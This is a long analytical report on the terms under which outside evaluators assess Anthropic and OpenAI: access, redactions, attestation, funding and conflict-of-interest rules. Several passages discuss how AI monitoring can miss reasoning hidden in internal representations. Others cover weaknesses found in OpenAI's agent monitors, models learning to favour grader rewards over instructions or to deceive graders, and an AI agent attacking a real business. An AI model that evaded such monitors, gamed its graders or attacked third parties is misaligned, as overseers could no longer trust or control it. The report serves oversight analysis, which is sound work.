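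The rule protects employees too, because Anthropic would find it hard to justify dismissing someone merely for talking to METR a lot. But the public accounts cover only which subjects employees can discuss, not which apps they can use, and apps were part of OpenAI's dispute with its researchers. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. Reuters does not report whether Anthropic agreed. An employee who writes to METR's team on company systems should probably assume that Anthropic can read the message.

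METR has its own rules to reassure companies that share so much. Under its confidentiality policy, an extract of which METR (2026) published in February, staff must not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They can say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task", since someone who has seen unreleased models would give away a secret by saying so. These limits give company employees less reason to fear that a candid answer will turn up in a METR researcher's social media posts. But if Anthropic makes a misleading public claim, METR staff who know better have to wait for METR to respond officially.

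### Whether the exclusions could hide a danger

An exclusion can do more damage than a redaction, because METR may not know that anything is missing when Anthropic withholds a fact from it. If Anthropic only redacts the fact from a report, METR has still seen it, can take it into account and can tell readers whether it mattered.

Architecture is the most worrying category because a model's design can affect how well people can supervise it. If a model did more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in text, staff who monitor the text would miss more of what the model is planning. OpenAI's researchers had pressed their company about readable reasoning for this reason. If an engineer at Anthropic treated the whole subject as architecture, METR could overestimate how well the company's monitoring works.

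METR could avoid this mistake without learning how the design works. An engineer could tell it that the written reasoning leaves out some of the model's thinking, and help it measure how often the monitors fail as a result. Anthropic could limit the exclusion to the design itself and tell staff to share any effects on safety. METR might still miss a danger that only someone who understood the design would think to test for.

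The other two exclusions, for customer conversations and legally privileged material, are easier to defend. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations, and a company that shows legal advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep it out of court. But customer conversations may contain the best evidence of how people misuse a model. And after an accident, such as an AI agent attacking a real business during a test, lawyers may run the internal inquiry, and much of what they write will be privileged. METR could ask for anonymised examples of customer conversations and for the logs underlying an inquiry. Logs do not usually become privileged just because a lawyer has read them.

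METR could also count the questions that employees declined to answer and publish the total for each category. Few readers would worry if staff declined two questions about architecture, but forty refusals would suggest that the exclusion was too broad or that staff were using it to avoid awkward subjects.

### Why Anthropic pays Accenture

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's work at Anthropic. Its job is to assess whether models behave as intended, try to provoke bad behaviour and test safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. The article does not say how much of Anthropic's investment will be paid to Accenture.

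Anthropic told AFP that it was funding the work directly because of its "importance and urgency". It said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", and it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators until such funding exists. The urgency argument is reasonable, because a common fund would need contributors, rules and someone to run it, and companies could build several new models before it paid for its first evaluation. But Anthropic has set no public deadline for the change, and a temporary arrangement can last for years if it suits both sides.

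A paid firm may fear losing business if it criticises its client, a familiar problem with accountants. In the public letter signed in September, AI researchers objected only to payment that depends on the evaluator's findings, so the letter would not rule out Anthropic's payments. Yet Anthropic could pay the full fee for a harsh report and choose another firm next time, and Accenture's staff would know this even without a contract clause linking their pay to their conclusions.

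Anthropic's own standard is stricter than the letter in one respect. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large consulting firm and could presumably survive without Anthropic's money. Faculty might find it harder to do without that money if the contract came to pay for much of its staff, so a test of financial dependence should cover the team doing the work as well as the parent company. No embedded evaluator can fully meet the operational part of the standard, since even METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on its machines.

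Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, which makes the conflict worse. A damning evaluation could lose Accenture the evaluation contract and make the tools harder to sell. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would inform its safety work. This may well be true, but a firm can learn how businesses use AI without promoting the products it evaluates.

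AFP, ITPro and Asianet Newsable did not mention this other business when they reported the evaluation deal, so readers who relied on them could not take it into account. Accenture could solve this by stating in every evaluation what Anthropic pays for the work and what the rest of the relationship is worth. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to evaluate other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but might also make it reluctant to become known in the industry as a harsh evaluator.

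### What the two arrangements have produced

In September, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" but said the details were "still being worked out". By mid-October, it described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Reuters placed SecureBio at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels but did not say where Accenture belonged. If Accenture is also at the lowest level, Anthropic both pays Accenture and decides whether it can publish.

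METR published three pieces on Anthropic in the three weeks after the October announcement, all from projects that began under earlier terms. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and noted that they had not had the access described in the announcement. The other two pieces came from the study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this study began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from them.

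The study shows what an evaluator can learn inside a company. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

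They also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

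The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether it has reached an early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account, but it let readers see this disagreement.

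Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative for their conclusions about risk, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers can learn that METR found nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but they cannot check how it reached that view. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on "opaque judgment".

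Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up, which does not clearly fit any of the categories reported for the embedded team. If that list of categories is complete, METR's embedded staff could publish much of the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November. If it also covers anything that speeds up research, their first report on the subject could be just as hard to check.

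## OpenAI's pilot review and its agreements with four assessors

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood were also reviewing the software that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. This separate project ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and had stricter terms than the investigation of the attack. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. The agreements gave the assessors more right to explain what they could not publish, but left OpenAI with a lot of control over whom they could talk to.

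### Three weeks under escort

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Reuters reports that they could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the pilot was meant to show what deep access for outsiders could look like.

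The escorts and devices made it harder for a researcher to leave with code a rival would want. But an escort also sees whom the researcher meets, so an employee worried about the monitoring would probably have had to raise the concern in front of a colleague.

The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. They tested the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Their findings are therefore a poor guide to how well the system worked by the time they became public.

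OpenAI received a private 61-page report, and a broad public summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations, and that they expected more transparency in future ones.

Keeping the long report private makes sense because a detailed account of the monitors' weaknesses could help someone evade them. The ban on mentioning redactions is harder to justify. A sentence saying that OpenAI had removed one finding about its monitors would let readers know the summary was incomplete without helping an attacker.

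### Four assessors with different terms

Ten days after Altman's pledge of "employee-like access", OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that a developer should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors. Apollo Research and METR had worked with the company before. The other two are Goodfire, which builds tools for studying what happens inside a model, and Transluce, a research lab that analyses how AI systems behave.

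The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the work, which thezvi quotes at length, with payment details from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Main access | What it can publish | Payment |
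|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, after redactions | OpenAI pays |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI pays |
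| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions | None, but may accept computing credits |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Findings, after redactions, but no results about internal-only models | None, but may accept computing credits |

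The assessors also get different amounts of time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, which OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow with about eight weeks in early 2027. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another review of the company's monitoring, broader than the summer pilot, but had not settled its scope at the time of OpenAI's announcement.

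Goodfire's work is the least like an independent evaluation. Its staff will help OpenAI find and fix problems, which could make the models safer, but a firm that helps debug a training run is badly placed to tell the public whether the run went well. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

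Apollo has a milder version of this problem. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. It could be judging methods that it helped to improve. But their earlier work together produced at least one result that OpenAI might not have welcomed. They found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour whatever the system grading them seemed to reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

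Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also, in many cases, approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI has good reason to vet people who will see its source code, but it could use the same power to keep out a critic. For example, OpenAI might object to METR sending Greenblatt, whom its security officers reportedly suspected of leaking. The public would not know whether the company feared another leak or another critical report. An assessor could help by publishing how many of its proposed staff OpenAI had rejected.

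### Redactions that readers can see

Apollo's terms on redaction are better for readers than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Suppose an evaluator runs five tests on a company's monitoring software. The software passes four and fails one, and the evaluator concludes that the monitoring is adequate but has a serious gap. The company removes the failed test because its description reveals how the software works. It also removes the words "but has a serious gap", since they hint at the same information.

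Under the rules of the summer pilot, readers would see four passes and a conclusion that the monitoring is adequate, with no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Under Apollo's rules, the evaluator could add, without revealing the company's secret, that the company had removed a result and that the full evidence was less favourable than the published evidence.

A ban on disclosing redactions also makes a report less convincing when nothing important was removed from it. In the redaction summary of its Frontier Risk Report, METR could state that, apart from the cases it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR and Redwood could not make such a statement about the summer pilot without OpenAI's consent, even if OpenAI had removed nothing important. If a company consents only when the redactions are harmless, readers should worry when there is no statement. But they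 can do this only if they know that the evaluator needed consent.

METR and Redwood were at least free to tell readers about the restriction. Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and says OpenAI's agreement to it was an essential part of the pilot.

Funding does not determine these terms. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet in the summer it accepted a ban on disclosing redactions. OpenAI pays Apollo, which obtained a much wider right to explain what is missing. Payment may still affect how hard an assessor presses the company, so readers need to know both the funding and the disclosure rules.

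OpenAI's promise not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable gives limited protection, because most damaging findings about a company's internal models will include something confidential, which will usually give OpenAI another reason to remove them. OpenAI can also refuse to show Apollo information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to do this merely because the information would look bad, but Apollo may find it hard to tell what the real reason was.

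According to Infobae, the complete reports will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and its members can talk directly to the assessors. The committee is above the staff who request the redactions, so a manager cannot use a redaction to hide a problem from it. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment, and the public has to trust it to act on what it reads.

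### The attestation rule

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo must send any follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before they have any substantive conversation.

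Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI gives an attestation, a formal confirmation that the information is true, or if Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

For example, an approved engineer might tell Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for three days during a training run because it was slowing the work down. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo could also look for a three-day gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, publish on that basis even if OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account.

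If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find the records, the engineer's claim stays out of the report. Apollo could still write that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation about the monitoring, so Apollo could not tell whether the monitor had covered the whole run. Readers would know the question was open, but they probably wouldn't know that an engineer had already answered it.

The rule protects OpenAI from mistakes. The engineer may have misremembered the dates, or may not know that a second monitor was running. The rule also protects readers from false reassurance, because an employee's claim that the team always runs every test needs the same confirmation as a complaint. An attestation is worth more than a casual remark because the company has formally committed itself to it. Epoch would have been in a stronger position if OpenAI had formally confirmed its unwritten promise about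 FrontierMath.

But the rule suppresses true information that was never recorded. A manager may discourage a test without writing anything down, or a team may ignore warnings because it has seen too many false alarms. Interviews are often the only way to learn about these things, and OpenAI is unlikely to confirm that its managers discouraged a test. Even when records could prove a claim, they may fall outside the models, periods and questions that Apollo and OpenAI agreed on.

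A lawsuit gave OpenAI a further reason for caution in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". A formal confirmation that staff had switched off a monitor could become evidence in such a case, so OpenAI's lawyers might advise against giving one, even if everyone involved knew it was true.

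This makes a refusal hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the claim is false, because it is true and embarrassing, because it contains a trade secret, or because nobody can determine whether it is true. Readers would learn much more from a refusal if the company had to say which of these reasons applied. OpenAI could still give a false reason, but that would be riskier than giving none.

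Asking for an attestation can also expose the employee. If OpenAI has approved ten people to speak to Apollo and only two of them worked on the monitor, a question about those three days suggests that one of the two was probably the source. The dismissals gave staff reason to worry about this. Apollo could make guessing harder by asking the same routine questions about every training run, such as when each monitor was off. The company would then be unable to tell which question had come from an interview.

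OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. On this view, the attestation rule gives assessors a way to publish information that a confidentiality agreement might otherwise block completely. That is a fair defence of the rule for ordinary technical facts, but it does not help an employee who believes the company is hiding a danger, because OpenAI would learn of the conversation before it began.

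### The argument over Altman's pledge

Critics mostly accepted that OpenAI had chosen good assessors but complained that their access was nothing like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

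An evaluator who can read a company's Slack can find things that nobody thought to mention. For example, an engineer may complain to a colleague that a test keeps failing, but never put this in a formal document or raise it in an interview. But staff also use Slack for private and commercially sensitive conversations, and they might move to other apps if they knew outsiders were reading. OpenAI could have offered partial access, for instance to the channels where staff discuss safety tests.

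Korbak called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that in the week he left OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised continuing, employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. Both men have a grievance against the company, but anyone can compare the published terms with Altman's words.

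Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which may be the most important gap. In the essay that prompted Altman's pledge, Amodei had made such checks one of the main jobs of embedded evaluators. Transluce's follow-up in 2027 would come closest to this, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how test results affect decisions to release a model.

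Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate, and that it gave each of them different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Terms can reasonably differ, since someone studying a model's internal workings needs different access from someone reviewing its tests. They become a problem if a company can make assessors compete by offering the best access to whoever asks for the least freedom to publish.

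Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote in reply that assessors would have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thought it plausibly met those commitments, but noted that the company had not mentioned Altman's pledge.

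The two sides seem to have different ideas of what an evaluator is for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Ahmad likewise defended the new access by saying assessors need it to check important safety claims. Apollo's assignment closely fits this view, since Apollo will test four claims, including one that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

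An assessor checking a specific claim needs only the records relevant to that claim, not everyone's messages, and a narrow scope can help by making clear what would count as a failure. But this approach works only for dangers someone has already thought of. Altman's critics want evaluators who can follow an unexpected lead into another team or another model, as a curious employee could. METR has more of this freedom at Anthropic, where staff may share most information with it by default.

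The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Few people would say that a visitor who stays for six weeks, has no access to Slack and can talk only to approved colleagues has "employee-like" access. OpenAI itself says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. The summer pilot does not count against Altman in the same way, because he made the pledge a month after it ended.

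The assessors have not claimed that the promise is fulfilled. Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and its announcement explains the limits on its access. Transluce also set out the conditions its staff would work under. Another commentator, Nathan Calvin, considered the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. It will be easier to check whether OpenAI does so because the collaborations are short, and it will soon have to decide whether to renew them and on what conditions.

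### What METR had asked for

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had outlined a broad survey of misalignment, which is when models act against their developer's intentions. Mother Jones describes the proposal as an attempt to comprehensively understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. In OpenAI's version, METR will start with a single training run.

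Within that run, METR is free to decide what to look for, examine the model's attempts at tasks and run its own experiments on checkpoints. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible place to start because it may well have produced some of the company's most capable models. METR may also find more by studying one run closely than by skimming many.

The danger is that the worst behaviour happened outside the run METR studied. A model might behave well throughout the largest run and then start hiding its mistakes months later, when OpenAI's engineers use it as an agent. Another model might learn to deceive its graders in a smaller run that nobody considered important. METR's account could be accurate and reassuring about the run it studied, and readers could easily mistake it for an assessment of OpenAI's models in general.

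According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, with the Hugging Face attack as its example. Incidents are valuable evidence because they show what models do outside tests, and an assessor who sees only one training run will miss most of them. In July, METR had published a separate outline of the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings.

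The proposal also went further on technical access. For independent experiments, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include OpenAI's simulation tools and the code it uses to train models.

With checkpoints and records, METR can find out when in training a model began to cheat and test which situations lead it to cheat. With the training code, it could also investigate the cause. If it suspected that one kind of reward had taught the model to cheat, it could train one small model with that reward and another without it, then compare the two. Without the code, METR would have to ask OpenAI to run the experiment or rely on the company's explanation of what went wrong.

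A full survey would be a lot of work for both sides. OpenAI's engineers would have to explain many systems to outsiders. METR would have more secrets to protect, and would need many more staff to examine every model than to examine one run. To reduce this work, OpenAI could give METR a short description of every large training run and every serious incident from the past year, and let METR, rather than OpenAI, choose which ones to study in depth.

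## Evaluators' own conflict-of-interest rules

An evaluator often has to accept a developer's terms on access and redactions, but it decides what money it takes, whom it assigns to the work and what it tells readers about both. METR and Apollo Research have each written rules on these choices. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Transluce founded and chairs, published a third set, the voluntary standard AEF-1, in December 2025.

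Evaluators largely wrote AEF-1 themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the standard's authors. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), all three organisations were founding members of the Forum, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. The Office is not a complete outsider, since it pays METR for technical advice. Evaluators know where the pressure on their work comes from, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet.

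### The three sets of rules

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and what those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person with no ties to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading it all. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test and doubts that the Forum's members would pass it.

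Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives four short rules from a longer internal policy. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises several of AEF-1's clauses.

The table compares the main provisions. Tokens are the units in which companies charge for the use of their models.

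| | METR | Apollo Research | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None for risk assessments; no donations made or directed by staff of frontier AI companies | Fair market value, never dependent on the outcome | Developer must not control the evaluator financially |
| Free model access | Accepts free tokens and discloses this | Not in the published norms | General duty to disclose potential conflicts |
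| Shareholdings | Reasonable-person test | No one with a financial interest in a developer works on its evaluation; no investments from organisations under evaluation | Evaluator must disclose any stake that the developer's competitor holds in it |
| Personal relationships | Reasonable-person test | Not in the published norms | General duty to disclose potential conflicts |
| Job moves | Reasonable-person test | Not in the published norms | Checklist question on staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor |
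| Recusal and disclosure | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Recusal for financial interests; no published rule on telling readers | Disclosure of potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |
| Editorial control | Seeks timely publication and openness about redactions | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results | Developer must not control the evaluator as an organisation |

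METR's test can catch a conflict that nobody anticipated, such as an evaluator writing a book with one of the developer's engineers. But METR's own staff have to imagine how an outsider would react, and in *Kensington* the Third Circuit did not trust insiders to do this.

Apollo's rule on financial interests leaves less room for argument. Someone who owns shares in OpenAI cannot work on Apollo's evaluation of OpenAI, even if most outsiders would not object. But the rule is also narrower, and might not cover an evaluator married to a company's head of safety, depending on how Apollo treats a spouse's salary and shares.

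Outsiders cannot easily check whether an evaluator meets AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to twelve evaluation projects, using public documents. The contracts were not public, so the researchers had to judge access and independence from observable signs. Someone reading a completed checklist has similarly little to check it against and mostly has to trust the answers.

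None of these rules guarantees an evaluator final control over what its report says. In its principles for working with companies, METR now favours openness about redactions, but in the summer of 2026 it accepted OpenAI's ban on disclosing them. Apollo's rule against misrepresentation could be stronger if Apollo applied it to redactions as well as to its own writing, and refused to publish a report with an important gap that it could not explain.

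### Fees and free tokens

METR and Apollo disagree most about money. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks. It says independent funding has been crucial for choosing the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Apollo wants evaluation to grow into something like a larger, well-established industry, in which evaluators earn a fair price for their work. It generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay that price until a better system exists.

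Fees have a practical advantage because they grow with the amount of work. A developer that wants three evaluations pays for three, whereas a donor may not triple a grant. A market price also makes an inflated fee easier to spot. In a hypothetical case, if a four-month evaluation normally cost $2 million, a developer that paid $5 million would need to explain the difference. The developer could instead pay $2 million and donate the other $3 million, but Apollo's ban on other grants and investments rules that out. However, the market price may be hard to determine in a field with so few evaluators.

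Apollo's published rules do not address the conflict of interest that arises from hoping for repeat business. METR receives no fees from developers, but it accepts free tokens from them, including roughly $400,000 worth from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. METR uses these tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could withdraw them after a critical report, and METR would then have to buy tokens with donors' money or do less work.

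Apollo might have to refuse a similar gift under its own rules, because free tokens for unrelated research closely resemble a miscellaneous grant from a company it evaluates. METR would have to refuse the kind of fees Apollo accepts. Each organisation therefore rules out a source of influence that the other allows.

METR could narrow the difference by treating the two uses of free tokens separately. Tokens for testing a developer's own model are used to scrutinize that developer, and it would be odd to make a charity buy them from the company it is examining. Tokens for other research are closer to a gift. METR could pay for these, or publish how much it receives from each company each year.

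### Selling products to a company under evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum's public letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, allows payment that does not depend on the findings but rules out "other significant commercial business" with the developer.

The condition could affect the Forum's own members. Transluce's *Governance* lists its incident investigations and evaluations alongside Docent, a product for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. If a developer pays for Docent while Transluce evaluates its models, those payments are other commercial business. Whether they are significant depends on the amount, and the letter sets no threshold.

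The size of the sale matters more to the evaluator than to the developer. A developer that spends $100,000 a year on an evaluator's software would hardly notice the cost, but the sale would be 10% of the income of an evaluator that earns $1 million a year, and 0.2% for one that earns $50 million. A sensible threshold would therefore be based on the evaluator's income.

A small sale can still cause a conflict if the evaluation covers the product. Transluce's job at OpenAI is to judge how good the company's alignment tests are. If OpenAI's staff used Docent to analyse the results of those tests, Transluce would be partly judging its own software. There is no public evidence that they do. Transluce could settle the matter by stating in its report whether OpenAI uses or pays for Docent.

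Banning such products altogether would have drawbacks. A tool that helps outsiders understand an agent's behaviour is probably useful to the agent's developer too, and selling to many customers could make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. The letter's limit makes more sense for sales to companies that the evaluator is assessing or expects to assess soon. Apollo's published rules would not clearly stop such sales either, because they cover grants and investments from these companies but not purchases.

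### METR's six levels of confidentiality

Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can tell the public. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. It labels documents and Slack channels with their level, so employees do not have to remember what is secret.

At METR's strictest level of confidentiality, only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the unreleased model's answers and know which developer made it, what it can do and when they are testing it. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to the company as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work.

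As a result, the public may not know that an evaluation is happening until it is over. Suppose a journalist asks whether METR has tested a model that a company will release next week. METR's staff can't confirm it, and they avoid denying it because a denial can also reveal information. If the tests have found something alarming, the public has to wait for METR's official report, published on whatever terms METR agreed with the developer.

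METR also warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge of the subject. A researcher who had just tested an unreleased model could reveal its abilities by making a confident forecast, and could also profit from what they knew if the market pays real money.

Companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models without protections like these. Apollo is at least as cautious. It gives every new project the highest level of secrecy by default, and someone has to justify lowering it. It does this partly because its own research could be dangerous if misused.

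Secrecy inside an evaluator can make conflicts harder to notice. A METR employee might know that a colleague's brother works at a developer without knowing that the colleague is testing that developer's model. Somebody at METR has to know both facts to notice the conflict. METR's confidentiality policy also covers its funding and its relationships with companies. METR names many of its donors and discloses the free tokens it receives, but it decides how much of this information to publish.

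### Recent jobs and competing companies

Bak-Coleman published his two posts on 28 November and 3 December 2026. In the first, he described donors who invest in AI companies and also fund evaluators, and staff who move between the two. He reports only one response from people involved in the Forum, who pointed him to AEF-1. He read it and concluded that it was full of loopholes. He also dismisses claims that AI might destroy humanity, which many of these evaluators take seriously, but readers can check most of his points about AEF-1 without sharing that view.

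Several of his criticisms depend on the difference between AEF-1's general rule and its checklist. The general rule, in section 2.4, requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. He claims that none of the checklist's specific questions would catch certain obvious conflicts. Even if he is right, an evaluator who took the general rule seriously would disclose them.

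The clearest gap is past employment. The question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month can answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past interests too. PNAS, a leading American science journal, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then helped with METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his previous job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on how persuasive AI can be, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models handle mental health.

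Hewitt's case seems more serious because he had contributed to OpenAI's own account of a model he later evaluated, though apparently on a different subject. Banning former employees would be a mistake, since they know where a company's problems are likely to be. But they may go easy on old colleagues, hold a grudge or still own shares. If the report stated their old job and leaving date, readers could allow for all of this.

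Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances, but Bak-Coleman points out that it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work.

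Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If a developer's rival invests in an evaluator, the evaluator could be too harsh on that developer instead of too kind, which also misleads readers. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology partly address this problem on the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

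### Friends, relatives and donors

To illustrate the gap on personal ties, Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then assesses the company. No specific question on the checklist would cover this. The general rule would, but only if the evaluator himself decided that his sister's shares were relevant.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has a more demanding rule for its own staff. Employees who investigate grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict. They disclose any that may overlap with their grants, including ties to family, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers and professional mentors. A list written before a project begins is harder to adjust when a potential conflict comes up later.

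Evaluators could keep such lists without publishing anyone's name. For example, when METR discloses that its evaluators have friends at AI companies, it could also say whether those friends worked on the model being evaluated.

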